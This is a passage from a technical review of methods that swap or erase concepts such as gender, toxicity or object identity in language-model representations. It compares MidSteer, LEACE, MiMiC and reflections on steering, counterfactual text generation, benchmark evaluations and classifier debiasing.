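| LEACE-Switch, 4 | 2.0 / 7.1 | 5.7 / 3.0 | 9.7 |
| MidSteer, 1 | 9.7 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 9.8 | 9.7 |
| MidSteer, 2 | 1.2 / 8.6 | 0.0 / 9.8 | 9.7 |
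| MidSteer, 3 | 0.1 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 9.8 | 9.7 |
| MidSteer, 5 | 0.1 / 9.6 | 0.0 / 9.8 | 7.8 |

The methods differ most clearly on questions about motorcycles. Both reflections turn many of these answers into answers about horses, as expected from the geometry, while MidSteer leaves them unchanged at every strength.

A strength of 1 changed almost nothing here, although in theory it makes MidSteer swap the concept completely. One possible reason is that the researchers fitted the maps to the last token of each prompt, which creates the same kind of mismatch as in the toxicity experiment. Another is that the edit changes only the output of the attention layers, so the word "horse" in the prompt can still reach later layers by other routes. In the image experiments, where they fitted the maps to every image patch, a strength of 1 made the image generator SDXL draw motorcycles instead of horses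 and left requested motorcycles almost unchanged.

Someone using MidSteer on a language model therefore has to find the right strength by testing. On Llama 2, a strength of 3 worked well for all three pairs, but a strength of 5 also changed answers about similar concepts. When dogs were swapped for cats, the wolf score of answers about wolves fell from 9.5 to 6.3, and their cat score rose to 3.9. When chihuahuas were swapped for muffins, the dog score of answers about dogs fell from 9.7 to 3.7, and their muffin score rose to 3.1. Answers about legislators hardly changed in either case. This fits the formula, which moves each vector in proportion to how much of the source concept it contains. The right strength also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5 14B, answers to questions about dogs still had a dog score of 4.8 at a strength of 3, according to the Llama judge, and 2.1 at a strength of 5.

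Some of the paper's tables compare the methods at equal strengths, which favours MidSteer. The reflections need twice MidSteer's nominal strength for a full swap, so MidSteer at 2 should be compared with the reflections at 4. In that comparison, MidSteer still does better for horses and dogs, but not for chihuahuas. MidSteer at 2 scored 4.0 for chihuahua and 3.5 for muffin, while LEACE-Switch at 4 scored 0.2 and 6.9. MidSteer needed a strength of 3 to do better than that, with scores of 0.2 and 7.9.

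The table also compares swapping with erasing, because LEACE-Switch at a strength of 1 is the LEACE erasure. The erasure left the horse score at 9.7, while the swap lowered it to 3.9, and neither affected the answers about cows. An informal test described on a forum found something similar for gender. It measured bias by how strongly a small model preferred "he" in sentences about men and "she" in sentences about women, from 0 for no preference to 1. Projecting out a gender direction reduced the bias from 0.87 to 0.73, while reflecting across it changed the bias to −0.29, reversing the preference. When the direction was found a second way, the bias was 0.82 after projection and 0.68 after reflection. The swap did not seem to damage the text more than the projection. But the test is only weak evidence, because the experimenter judged the damage by eye and measured the bias on the same sentences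 used to find the direction.

### Swapping toxicity for helpfulness

*MidSteer* also reports a swap from toxicity to helpfulness. Chat models often refuse to write toxic text on request, so the researchers used prompts that were already toxic and scored the continuations with a toxicity classifier. On Llama 2 7B, MidSteer lowered the average score from 0.371 to 0.309 at a strength of 3 and to 0.281 at 5. LEACE-Switch only lowered it to about 0.34, and the plain reflection had almost no effect. At a strength of 5, the reflection also damaged unrelated answers, lowering their average concept score from 8.5 to 3.1.

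These results are less convincing than those for horses. The toxicity score rose to 0.388 at a MidSteer strength of 1 and was higher at 4 than at 3, so it didn't fall steadily as the edit got stronger. On Qwen2.5 14B, the best results lowered the score from 0.265 to 0.245 with MidSteer and 0.244 with LEACE-Switch. Helpfulness, measured by a separate model, stayed at 0.117 on Llama 2 and 0.081 on Qwen. The edit therefore had some effect on toxicity in one model, but there is no sign that it replaced toxicity with helpfulness.

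### Reusing the same luck

When asked for a short story about a horse, the unedited Qwen2.5 14B wrote about horses in a meadow surrounded by old oaks. With MidSteer, it wrote about motorcycles that lived near a speedway. The swap may have changed the setting to suit motorcycles, but the model samples its words at random, so a second unedited story might not have had a meadow either. Averaging over hundreds of answers removes this problem for the concept scores, but it can't show what the edit did to a particular text.

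Ravfogel and colleagues solve this by giving the edited model the same luck as the original. Their method relies on a way of drawing words called the *Gumbel-max trick*. For each position *t* and each word *w* in the vocabulary, draw a random number *u*<sub>t</sub>(*w*) from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Add it to the model's score ℓ<sub>t</sub>(*w*) and choose the word with the highest total:

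$$w_t = \arg\max_{w}\ \big(\ell_t(w) + u_t(w)\big)$$

This gives every word exactly the probability the model assigns to it. All the randomness is in the noise *u*, so fixing the noise also fixes the text. The counterfactual uses the same noise with the edited model's scores.

For an existing text, nobody has recorded the noise, but one can draw noise that is consistent with the words that were chosen:

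1. Draw the winning word's total from a Gumbel distribution centred on the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated scores.
2. Draw every other word's total from a Gumbel distribution centred on that word's own score, and accept only values below the winner's total.
3. Subtract each word's score from its total to get its noise.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "he" and "she". The original model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and writes "he". The edited model gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. We can use the natural logarithms of these probabilities as scores, which are −0.22 and −1.61 before the edit and −0.92 and −0.51 after it.

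Suppose step 1 produces a total of 0.50 for "he", and step 2 produces −0.50 for "she". Subtracting the original scores gives noise of 0.72 for "he" and 1.11 for "she". With the edited scores, the totals become −0.20 for "he" and 0.60 for "she", so the counterfactual word is "she". If step 2 had produced −1.50 instead, the noise for "she" would have been 0.11. Its new total would have been −0.40, which is below −0.20, so the word would have stayed "he".

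Over many draws with shared noise, "he" changes to "she" half the time. An original "she" never changes, because the edit only made "she" more likely. Sharing the noise also means that an edit that does nothing always gives back the same text. Two independent samples from the unedited model would disagree 32% of the time.

With only two words to choose from, other reasonable ways of drawing a word would give the same answer as Gumbel noise. With more words, the choice of method matters. One alternative lays the words end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and picks the word at a random point. Suppose an edit raises the first word's probability from 0.2 to 0.3 and the second's from 0.2 to 0.4. A point at 0.25 would pick the second word before the edit and the first word after it, even though the edit raised the second word's probability more. Gumbel noise prevents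 such reversals, a property called counterfactual stability. This is a reason to use Gumbel noise, but it doesn't prove that Gumbel noise is the only right choice, because other methods have the same property.

### What common edits change by accident

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects. They gave GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences and let them write up to 25 more tokens. They then generated counterfactuals under several edits, including a MiMiC swap from male to female and a shift meant to make the model more truthful. They also compared Llama 3 with its instruction-tuned version, and used a method called MEMIT to change single facts in GPT2-XL's weights, such as the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome.

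Few of the sentences were related to these edits, so a precise edit should have left most of them unchanged. MEMIT came closest, with counterfactuals that differed from the originals by 10–15% in edit distance, the share of the text that must change to turn one version into the other. The other edits changed more. Ravfogel and colleagues print five randomly chosen pairs for each edit and model. MEMIT changed one of the five for each of its two facts, while the gender swap changed all five on both models. For example, Llama 3 originally wrote that a moth lived in Sri Lanka, but after the gender swap it wrote that the moth lived in New Guinea.

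A gender swap can probably be more precise than these results suggest. MiMiC is meant to move only the vectors of the source group, but here it moved the vector of every token, including those in sentences about moths. Ravfogel and colleagues had also fitted it only to biographies of professors. A version that first checked whether the text was about a man would presumably leave the sentences about moths unchanged.

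Edit distance also exaggerates small effects, because one changed word can change the rest of the sentence. The noise adds to this because it is fixed for each position in the text. If the edit makes the text one word longer, every later word moves to a new position and gets different noise, so the texts can diverge even if the edit has no further effect.

The method can also show whether an edit worked as intended. Ravfogel and colleagues collected 75 sentences in which GPT2-XL had mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. After the MEMIT edit, 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed the museum in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. Other details changed along with the city. In one case, GPT2-XL had originally written that Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in 1308, but in the counterfactual, Pope Hadrian founded it in 1108.

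The printed examples of the gender swap on biographies are worse. None of the five from GPT2-XL changes a male pronoun to a female one. Jonathan Fleischmann, an education researcher in Chicago, became a microbiologist in San Francisco, but the text still referred to "His research". The neuroscientist Ingo Holzinger, the only person with a female pronoun in the original text, changed from "she" to "he". Five examples are too few to estimate a success rate, but both versions of each text used the same sampling noise, so new random draws can't explain the change in Fleischmann's career.

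## Testing whether a swap gives the right counterfactual

Two swaps can both match the target group's distribution exactly and still send the same text to different points, as the comparison of mean matching with reflection showed. This can happen even if a representation is a single number. Suppose the numbers for men's texts are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and those for women's texts with mean 3 and variance 1. Adding 3 to each man's number produces exactly the women's distribution, and so does subtracting each man's number from 3. But the first swap sends a man's text at 1 to 4, while the second sends it to 2.

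This problem arises whenever both distributions have densities, because infinitely many maps then turn one exactly into the other, as De Lara and Ganassali (2025) point out in *What is a good matching of probability measures?* If each text is represented by a single number, one can choose the map that keeps the texts in the same order, which here means adding 3. Vectors have no natural order, so this rule can be extended to them in several ways, such as optimal transport or matching the coordinates one at a time, each given those already matched.

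For example, suppose both groups are Gaussian with mean (0, 0) and variance 1 in each coordinate. The coordinates are uncorrelated in the source group and have a correlation of 0.6 in the target group. Optimal transport sends a text at (1, 0) to (0.95, 0.32). Matching the first coordinate and then the second sends it to (1, 0.6), and the opposite order sends it to (0.8, 0). All three maps reproduce the target distribution exactly.

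De Lara and Ganassali identify the causal graphs and equations under which each type of map gives the true counterfactual. Data from the two groups can't show whether those assumptions hold. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) treats the choice of pairing as part of what a counterfactual statement means.

Comparing averages can't detect a wrong pairing either. If a swap reproduces the women's distribution exactly, a classifier's average prediction is the same on the swapped vectors as on women's vectors. The average effect of the swap is then the difference between the classifier's average predictions for the two groups, which one could compute without a swap. If the classifier's score is the number itself, both maps in the first example raise the score by 3 on average. But for the text at 1, adding 3 raises the score by 3, while subtracting the number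 from 3 raises it by 1. Testing the pairing therefore requires individual texts whose counterparts are known.

### Faithful to what?

At least three different texts could serve as the counterpart of a man's biography:

- **A minimal rewrite** changes only the gender markers, such as pronouns, "Mr" and first names. This is what the report calls a true counterfactual.
- **A typical counterpart** is a text that would be unremarkable among the women's biographies in the data.
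- **A structural counterfactual** is the text that would have been written if the person had been a woman, including everything that her gender would have changed along the way.

De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) show how these differ with an example in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*. Changing only the gender in the record of a 190 cm man produces a 190 cm woman. They reject such results as unrealistic and prefer to map the men's distribution onto the women's. If men average 178 cm and women 165 cm, with the same spread, optimal transport maps him to a 177 cm woman.

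De Lara and colleagues prove that optimal transport gives the same counterfactuals as some causal models, including common linear ones. In this example, the map would be right if being a woman simply subtracted 13 cm from a person's height. But if many of the men in the data came from a basketball website, the men's average height would be higher, so the map would subtract more than 13 cm. The result would still be typical of the women in the data, but part of the change would come from how the data was collected, not from gender.

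The same distinction applies to the biographies Avitan and colleagues decoded, where swaps from male to female often replaced "Dr." with "Ms". For a minimal rewrite, this is an error, because "Dr." does not indicate gender. It is harmful if the swap is meant to show whether a classifier treats equally qualified people differently. The swap also removes a sign of the person's qualifications, so the classifier's reaction to that loss would look like a reaction to gender.

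For a typical counterpart, the answer depends on which women one compares with. "Ms" may well be more common relative to "Dr." in all the women's biographies than in the men's, partly because the two groups differ in occupation. Among female physicians, though, "Dr." is presumably normal. Anyone who uses this standard must therefore decide whether the swap is allowed to change the person's occupation.

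In the decoded text, Dr. Meka became "Ms. Meka" but kept her PhD. Changing "Dr." to "Ms." could be right as a structural counterfactual for two reasons. The person might never have earned a doctorate as a woman, or the writer might have left out a woman's title. Only the second could justify this text. Bias in Bios doesn't record what the writer would have written if the person had been a woman, so it can't show whether the change is right.

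### Comparing a classifier's predictions

Most of the tests below compare the swapped vector with the vector of a minimal rewrite. Let *x* be the vector of the original text, *r*(*x*) the swapped vector and *x*′ the vector of the rewritten text. Lemberger and Saillenfest compare *r*(*x*) and *x*′ using a classifier that predicts a property of the text other than the swapped concept. The simplest measure is *agreement*, the share of texts for which the classifier gives *r*(*x*) and *x*′ the same label.

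A finer measure uses the probabilities *p* that the classifier assigns to the labels. The total variation distance between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac12 \sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

If rewriting a text raises the probability of joy from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowers that of fear from 0.5 to 0.3, the distance is 0.2. Averaged over the texts, three such distances matter:

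$$\text{error} = \mathrm{TV}\big(p(r(x)),\, p(x')\big), \quad \text{true effect} = \mathrm{TV}\big(p(x'),\, p(x)\big), \quad \text{estimated effect} = \mathrm{TV}\big(p(r(x)),\, p(x)\big)$$

To get exact rewrites, Lemberger and Saillenfest built EEEC+, a dataset of 40,000 artificial texts. Each text has one filler sentence and one sentence that names a person and contains an adjective that determines the person's mood (neutral, joyful, angry, afraid or sad). One version of the test changes the person's gender, so "Heidi found her in an amazing situation" becomes "Hugh found him in an amazing situation". A second version changes the person's perceived race by changing the first name.

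They trained mood classifiers on two versions of the data. In one, mood was independent of gender and race. In the other, mood was correlated with gender or race, so that 80% of the joyful texts but 20% of the rest were about women (or, for race, about African Americans). They then tested the regression-based swap on texts without this correlation.

| Concept | Mood in training data | Agreement on mood | Error | True effect | Estimated effect |
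|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Independent | 83% | 0.158 | 0.159 | 0.013 |
| Gender | Correlated | 72% | 0.237 | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| Race | Independent | 83% | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.020 |
| Race | Correlated | 74% | 0.228 | 0.192 | 0.211 |

Lemberger and Saillenfest conclude from the 83% that swapped vectors and rewritten texts lead to very similar predictions when mood is independent of the concept. But they don't discuss a baseline that can be read from the table, the error from leaving every vector unedited. This error equals the true effect, because *r*(*x*) would be *x*. For gender, it is 0.159, compared with 0.158 for the swapped vectors. When mood is correlated with the concept, the swapped vectors are slightly further from the rewritten texts than the unedited vectors are. By this measure, the swap did not bring the mood predictions noticeably closer to the right ones in any of the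 four tests.

The agreement figures lack the same baseline. In the independent case, the swap changed the predicted probabilities by only 0.013 on average, so the unedited vectors would probably have agreed with the rewrites about 83% of the time too.

The swap did change the concept. A gender classifier gave the swapped vector and the rewritten text the same label in 94–95% of cases, and a race classifier did so in 91–92%. When mood was correlated with gender, agreement on gender was slightly higher, but agreement on mood was much lower. Testing the swap with a gender classifier is therefore a poor substitute for testing its effect on another classifier.

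### Why rewriting had an effect when gender didn't matter

When mood was independent of gender, gender didn't help the classifier predict mood, yet rewriting a text moved its predictions by 0.159. The first name may explain this, because the rewrite replaces "Heidi" with "Hugh" as well as "her" with "him", and each name affects the vector in its own way. The swap replaces the average difference between female and male texts, so it can't reproduce the effect of a single name.

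The measure also adds up the sizes of these effects, so changes in opposite directions don't cancel. If rewriting raises the probability of joy by 0.159 for half of the texts and lowers it by 0.159 for the other half, the average change is zero, but the total variation distance is still at least 0.159.

A control that replaces "Heidi" with "Claire" and changes nothing else could test this explanation. If that also moved the predictions by about 0.159, the effect would come from changing names, not gender. Lemberger and Saillenfest don't report such a control.

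If the explanation is right, the estimate of 0.013 correctly suggests that the classifier doesn't systematically favour one gender. But it would mislead someone who wants to know whether a particular person would receive a different prediction under another name and pronoun, because the predictions do change.

In the correlated case, the swap overestimated the effect by 24% for gender and 10% for race. Lemberger and Saillenfest suspected that a few badly swapped texts were responsible, and ranked the texts by error. For gender, the true and estimated effects for individual texts had a correlation above 0.75 among the 66% of texts with the smallest errors, and above 0.5 among the 91% with the smallest errors.

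This evidence is weaker than it appears. For any text, the true and estimated effects can't differ by more than the error, so selecting texts with small errors almost guarantees that the two effects will be similar. Across all the texts, the correlation was below 0.5. Without rewritten texts, a user also can't tell which swaps belong to the good 66%.

### Restaurant reviews that people rewrote

The restaurant reviews mentioned earlier provide a more realistic test. They come from CEBaB, a benchmark Abraham and colleagues published in 2022. It contains 2,299 original reviews, along with edited versions in which people changed what the review says about the food, service, ambiance or noise. Each aspect is labeled positive, negative or unknown, and each review has a rating from one to five stars.

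Lemberger and Saillenfest compared the swap with a baseline from the original benchmark, which uses a similar real review as the counterfactual. To estimate the effect of better food, the baseline finds another review with a positive label for food and the same labels for service, ambiance and noise. The table shows the average change in the predicted number of stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

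| Aspect | Rewritten review | Swap | Similar real review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.83 | 2.15 | 1.87 |
| Service | 1.36 | 2.02 | 1.46 |
| Ambiance | 1.24 | 1.73 | 1.33 |
| Noise | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The swap ranks the four aspects correctly, but it overestimates the first three and underestimates noise. The similar review is closer in every row, with an average error of 0.08 stars against 0.42 for the swap, even though the classifier that supplied the aspect labels was right only 68% of the time.

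The swap does better when the new value is "unknown". Averaged over the four aspects, its error is 0.18 stars for changes from negative to unknown and 0.12 for changes from positive to unknown, while the similar review's errors are 0.21 and 0.23. (The researchers computed the swap's effects from original reviews and the true effects from pairs that could include two rewritten versions, so the texts behind the figures are not identical.)

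A likely reason the swap exaggerates is that restaurants with good service often have good food too. The swap moves the average vector of reviews that criticise the service to the average of those that praise it, and the difference between these averages includes any difference in what the reviews say about the food. The similar review has the same food label as the original, so it largely avoids this problem. This explanation fits the service row, where the swap overshoots most, but it doesn't explain why the swap underestimates the effect of noise.

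### Errors for individual reviews

An average can be right when the individual estimates are wrong, so Lemberger and Saillenfest also compared the estimated and true effects for each review. An effect is a list of changes in the probabilities of the five ratings. They measured the difference in three ways. The *cosine distance* compares only the directions of the two lists, the *norm difference* compares only their sizes, and the *L2 distance* is the straight-line distance between them.

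Suppose there were only three ratings, and rewriting a review changed their probabilities by (−0.6, 0.2, 0.4). An estimate of (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2) has a cosine distance of 0 because its direction is right, but a norm difference of 0.37 because it is half the size. An estimate of (0.4, 0.2, −0.6) has a norm difference of 0, although it implies that the rating will fall instead of rise. Its cosine distance is 1.79 and its L2 distance is 1.41.

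The table gives the average errors on CEBaB, with their standard deviations over ten training runs. The error for the random guess is the difference between two random sets of probabilities.

| Measure | Random guess | Similar real review | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 0.87 ± 0.03 |
| Norm difference | 0.67 ± 0.08 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.41 ± 0.04 |
| L2 distance | 0.93 ± 0.11 | 0.81 ± 0.14 | 0.71 ± 0.10 |

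Lemberger and Saillenfest conclude that the swap gives a better overall estimate of individual effects. The swap has lower average errors in size (norm difference) and L2 distance, but the similar review does better on direction, and the spreads overlap on all three measures. When they fitted the swap to positive and negative labels only, without treating "unknown" as a value, its norm difference and L2 distance matched the similar review's, at 0.49 and 0.81.

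The cosine distances are the most worrying result. A distance of 0.87 means that the cosine between the true and estimated effects averages only 0.13, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The swap therefore predicts the size of an individual effect better than it predicts which ratings become more likely. The test is too noisy to show that either method is better, and both leave much of the individual variation unexplained.

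### What a rewritten text leaves in place

Rewritten texts have limits too, so we can't always count their differences from a swap as errors in the swap, as we have so far. Lemberger and Saillenfest call the usual gender rewrites of Bias in Bios flawed because swapping the pronouns leaves everything else correlated with gender unchanged. If a biography says that a lawyer attended a women's college and leads an association of women lawyers, swapping the pronouns will produce a biography of a man with the same history.

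Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, accept this consequence deliberately. Their algorithm changes the grammatical gender of a Spanish noun, then uses the sentence's grammatical structure to correct the words that must agree with it. "El programador talentoso" (the talented programmer) becomes "la programadora talentosa". The algorithm leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, so a sentence about a woman who gave birth to six babies becomes one about a man who did. Such sentences are odd, but keeping the context fixed separates the effect of grammatical gender from the effect of the topics that usually accompany it.

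Amini and colleagues trained probes that predicted gender from the representations of whole sentences with more than 90% accuracy. When they added the rewritten sentences, so that each context occurred with both genders, accuracy fell to about 60%. The probes had evidently relied mostly on context, such as the topic. A swap fitted to ordinary texts may therefore change the context along with the gender.

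A swap and a minimal rewrite can therefore disagree even if both work as intended. When the swap produces a larger effect, the size of the gap doesn't show whether the swap changed correlated features it should have left alone or the rewrite kept features that a change of gender would have altered.

Agreement is easier to get on broad patterns. In Bias in Bios, Lemberger and Saillenfest looked for pairs of occupations that a classifier confuses for one gender but not the other, such as interior designer and architect, where it mistakes male interior designers for architects. Their swap recovered eight of the ten pairs that De-Arteaga and colleagues had found by rewriting the texts. This suggests that the swap finds the same main biases, but it doesn't test whether the swap gives the right vector for any particular person.

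Language models have made it cheaper to rewrite texts. For instance, *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses one to write versions of a question with a concept replaced or removed, and estimates the concept's effect from the change in another model's answers. A language model can also adjust the context where a rule can't, but the user then has to trust that it changed the right things.

### Counterfactuals from a known process

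Avitan and colleagues called for tests on synthetic data, where the researcher knows which features a concept influences. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built such a benchmark in *LIBERTy*, with three datasets: interviews with nurses about workplace violence, posts describing symptoms of a disease, and personal statements from job applicants. The texts average between 311 and 351 words, much longer than the artificial texts in EEEC+.

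For each dataset, Toker and colleagues wrote down a causal model with at least eight concepts. In the job applications, for example, gender affects an applicant's quality rating only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. A text and its counterfactual then come from the same process:

1. The program draws random noise and uses the causal model to compute the value of every concept.
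2. It picks a persona, which supplies details such as motivations and skills, and a template based on a real text.
3. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, writes the text from the concept values, the persona and the template.
4. For the counterfactual, the program changes one concept and recomputes the concepts that depend on it, with the same noise. GPT-4o then writes a new text with the same persona and template.

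GPT-4o always chooses the most likely next token, so chance plays no part in the wording. (Toker and colleagues mention the shared sampling noise of Ravfogel and colleagues as an alternative.) The result is a structural counterfactual. If an applicant's gender changes, the new statement may also describe a different education, because gender influences education in the causal model.

The causal models are invented, and the real job market may work differently. The benchmark can still test whether a method predicts how a classifier will respond to a change, because the classifier's responses are real.

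Toker and colleagues score each method in two ways. The *error distance* is the average of the three measures used for CEBaB. *Order-faithfulness* compares two possible changes to the same text, such as a change of gender and a change of education, by which would raise the probability of each label more. The score is the share of labels for which the method ranks the two changes in the same order as the true counterfactuals do, so random guessing should score about 0.5.

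Across five classifiers and all three datasets, the best method searched for a similar text that already had the new concept value, measuring similarity with an encoder trained on the classification task. Its error distance was 0.34 and its order-faithfulness was 0.74, compared with 0.55 and 0.49 for counterfactuals written by a language model. The researchers tested LEACE only on the disease posts, where erasing a symptom has a clear meaning. It scored 0.65 and 0.46 there, compared with 0.36 and 0.75 for the best method.

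These results reverse the ranking on CEBaB. According to Toker and colleagues, Gat and colleagues had found that counterfactuals written by a language model were better than similar real reviews at reproducing CEBaB's effects. Toker and colleagues argue that people and language models both approach the task by making small edits to a text. On this view, methods score well on CEBaB for imitating human editors, and the benchmark does not measure causal effects.

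That objection is convincing if the goal is a structural counterfactual, but if the goal is a minimal rewrite, a careful human edit is the right standard and a method succeeds by imitating it. The reversal also reflects the language model's limited information. Toker and colleagues specified which concepts to hold fixed and which could vary, but the model still had to guess how strongly gender affects education in an invented world. Real texts from the same process contain that information.

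Toker and colleagues didn't test a swap. A swap could have the same advantage as the search for similar texts, because it would be fitted to texts from the same process. But it could still fail on the disease posts, where symptoms of the same disease tend to occur together because the disease causes them. A swap fitted to posts with and without a headache would probably add other symptoms as well. In the causal model, giving a patient a headache doesn't change the disease, so it doesn't add the disease's other symptoms. The swapped vector could resemble that of a typical post about headaches and still be the wrong structural counterfactual.

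### Collecting pairs for a new swap

To test a swap on a new encoder or concept, a researcher can start with a modest set of texts and a minimal rewrite of each, then subtract each original's vector from its rewrite's. The pattern in these differences shows which map is suitable. If mean matching is suitable, the differences are all the same. If reflection is suitable, they lie along one line, are longer for texts further from the midplane, and point in opposite directions on its two sides. If MiMiC is suitable, they vary with the original vector in a way that depends on the two groups' covariances.

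In the example at the start of this section, originals at −1, 0 and 1 might have rewrites at 2, 3 and 4, which would support adding 3 to each original. Rewrites at 4, 3 and 2 would support subtracting each original from 3. The average difference is 3 in both cases, so only the individual pairs show which map is right.

Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes further checks on such differences:

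- **Few directions.** A small number of directions should account for most of the variation in the differences. If they don't, the concept has no compact linear form in that encoder.
- **Stability.** Two random halves of the pairs should give nearly the same directions, and so should pairs from different kinds of text.
- **Alignment.** Movement along these directions should match people's ratings of how much the concept changed.
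- **Leakage.** The movement should not be strongly correlated with changes in length, sentiment or topic.

Sood allows that a concept may fail these checks, in which case a researcher should not claim to have isolated it. For gender in biographies, the check for stability across kinds of text could compare biographies of nurses with those of surgeons. If the gender direction differs between the two occupations, a single shift fitted to all the biographies will be wrong for at least one occupation, however well it matches the women's average.

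A map must be tested on pairs that weren't used to fit it. The test should compare the swap's error with that of the unedited vectors. It should also include rewrites that change a name but not the gender, because how far these move the vectors shows how much of the measured effect gender can't explain.

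## Swapping or erasing to reduce bias in a classifier

A swap can make a classifier fairer even if it produces the wrong representation for many individual texts. To reduce bias, it only has to stop the classifier from treating men's and women's biographies differently. Researchers can check that on the original biographies, without true counterfactuals.

### Two measures of bias

Suppose a classifier sorts 200 biographies, half of them about men, into nurses and surgeons.

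| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses the classifier recognises | 12 of 20 | 72 of 80 |
| Surgeons the classifier recognises | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| Biographies it labels "nurse" | 20 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

The classifier correctly labels 60% of the male nurses and 90% of the female ones, so the TPR gap for nurses is 0.30. For surgeons, the rates are 90% and 80%, and the gap is 0.10. The root mean square of the two gaps is 0.224, which is higher than their average of 0.20 because squaring gives larger gaps more weight.

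*Demographic parity* holds if the classifier gives each label to the same share of men as of women, regardless of their true occupations. Here, 20% of the men and 76% of the women get the label "nurse", a difference of 0.56, and the difference for "surgeon" is also 0.56. Saillenfest adds the differences for all the labels, which gives 1.12 here, on a scale from 0 (parity) to 2. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, seem to average the differences instead. Their 0.0204 for Bias in Bios is Saillenfest's 0.572 divided by 28, the number of occupations.

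The two measures can conflict. A perfect classifier would have no TPR gap, but it would label 20% of the men and 80% of the women as nurses, which raises the second measure from 1.12 to 1.20. A classifier that satisfied demographic parity could label at most 140 of the 200 biographies correctly. Complete erasure forces this parity, because a classifier that uses only a vector with no information about gender must give each label to men and women at the same rate. It therefore rules out perfect accuracy when occupation and gender are correlated.

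### Four procedures

Researchers have used swaps and erasures to reduce bias in four ways:

1. *Erase the concept.* Apply an erasure to every vector, train the classifier on the results, and apply the same erasure to each new text's vector.
2. *Move everyone to one value.* Swap every man's vector to female, leave the women's vectors in place, and train the classifier on the result. Treat new texts in the same way.
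3. *Add swapped vectors.* Keep the original training vectors and add a swapped copy of each, with the same occupation label. Leave new texts unedited.
4. *Add swapped texts.* Do the same with texts, which can come from an inversion model or from rewriting.

Adding swapped examples balances the training data. In the example above, adding copies of 80 female nurses with the gender swapped raises the number of male nurses from 20 to 100. Doing the same for the other groups gives 100 nurses and 100 surgeons of each gender, so gender no longer helps to predict the occupation.

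Discarding texts could also balance the data, but it can leave very few of them. According to *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the training set of Bias in Bios has 973 female paralegals and 173 male ones, so a balanced subset could contain at most 346 paralegals. The researchers needed 1,100, so they created more by editing the gender in existing biographies.

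### Moving everyone to one value

In 2024, Singh and colleagues moved vectors in Bias in Bios so that all the biographies were represented as female, using predicted genders to choose which vectors to move. They then trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict occupation. The table shows the root-mean-square gap in true positive rate (TPR) and the accuracy for three encoders.

| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 7B |
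|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 / 79.9% | 0.168 / 67.6% | 0.143 / 78.6% |
| LEACE | 0.137 / 79.7% | 0.093 / 67.0% | 0.133 / 79.5% |
| Mean matching | 0.141 / 79.7% | 0.094 / 67.0% | 0.139 / 79.7% |
| MiMiC | 0.093 / 78.5% | 0.070 / 66.0% | 0.085 / 78.3% |

MiMiC reduced the gap by 40–58% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. A method that corrects the classifier's outputs instead of its inputs left a larger gap and had lower accuracy. Its gap was 0.146 at 74.2% accuracy with BERT, and 0.112 at 62.7% with GPT-2.

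LEACE and mean matching gave nearly the same results, although LEACE erases gender and mean matching swaps it. LEACE removes the direction *d* between the group means, so it gives the same output for *x* and for the shifted vector *x* + *d*. The mean-matched vectors therefore contain everything in LEACE's output, plus each text's position along one direction out of 768, and a linear classifier can do little with that extra coordinate.

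MiMiC's advantage must then come from matching the covariances, not from swapping itself. Moving everyone's vectors with MiMiC is also a kind of erasure. If all the vectors were then rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, they would no longer resemble women's vectors in particular, but a logistic regression trained on them without a penalty on large weights would still make exactly the same predictions.

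Recognition rates depend on the spread of the scores as well as their mean. Suppose a classifier labels a text "nurse" if its score is above zero. Female nurses have normally distributed scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so the classifier recognises 84% of them. If male nurses have the same mean but a standard deviation of 2, it recognises only 69%. Matching the means can't close this gap. MiMiC can narrow it, but it matches the spread over all men and all women rather than within each occupation, which may be one reason gaps of 0.07 to 0.09 remain.

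MiMiC also reduced *bias by neighbours*, the tendency of vectors to cluster by gender even when no linear probe can separate the groups. Singh and colleagues sampled 1,000 biographies and counted how many of each one's nearest neighbours had the same gender. After MiMiC, the share among the 128 nearest was about 52%, and mean matching was less effective. They treat 52% as chance level because 52% of the biographies are men's, but chance level for a woman's biography is 48%, so the average is about 50% and very slight clustering may remain. The test also compares only nearby vectors, so a trained neural network might still recognise gender.

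### When the concept predicts the answer

Singh and colleagues also tested a case where the concept and the task are strongly linked. They trained a classifier to recognise positive and negative sentiment from Llama 2's vectors for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Across subsets of the data, the share of African-American English tweets that were positive varied from 50% to 95%, with the opposite imbalance in the other dialect. Every subset had equal numbers of tweets in each dialect and with each sentiment. They moved the vectors of the Standard American English tweets to the other dialect.

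| Share of African-American English tweets that are positive | TPR gap: unedited / mean matching / MiMiC | Accuracy: unedited / mean matching / MiMiC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.064 / 0.047 / 0.048 | 84.5% / 84.5% / 83.8% |
| 80% | 0.134 / 0.021 / 0.041 | 88.1% / 73.6% / 73.4% |
| 95% | 0.193 / 0.069 / 0.086 | 90.7% / 64.7% / 64.7% |

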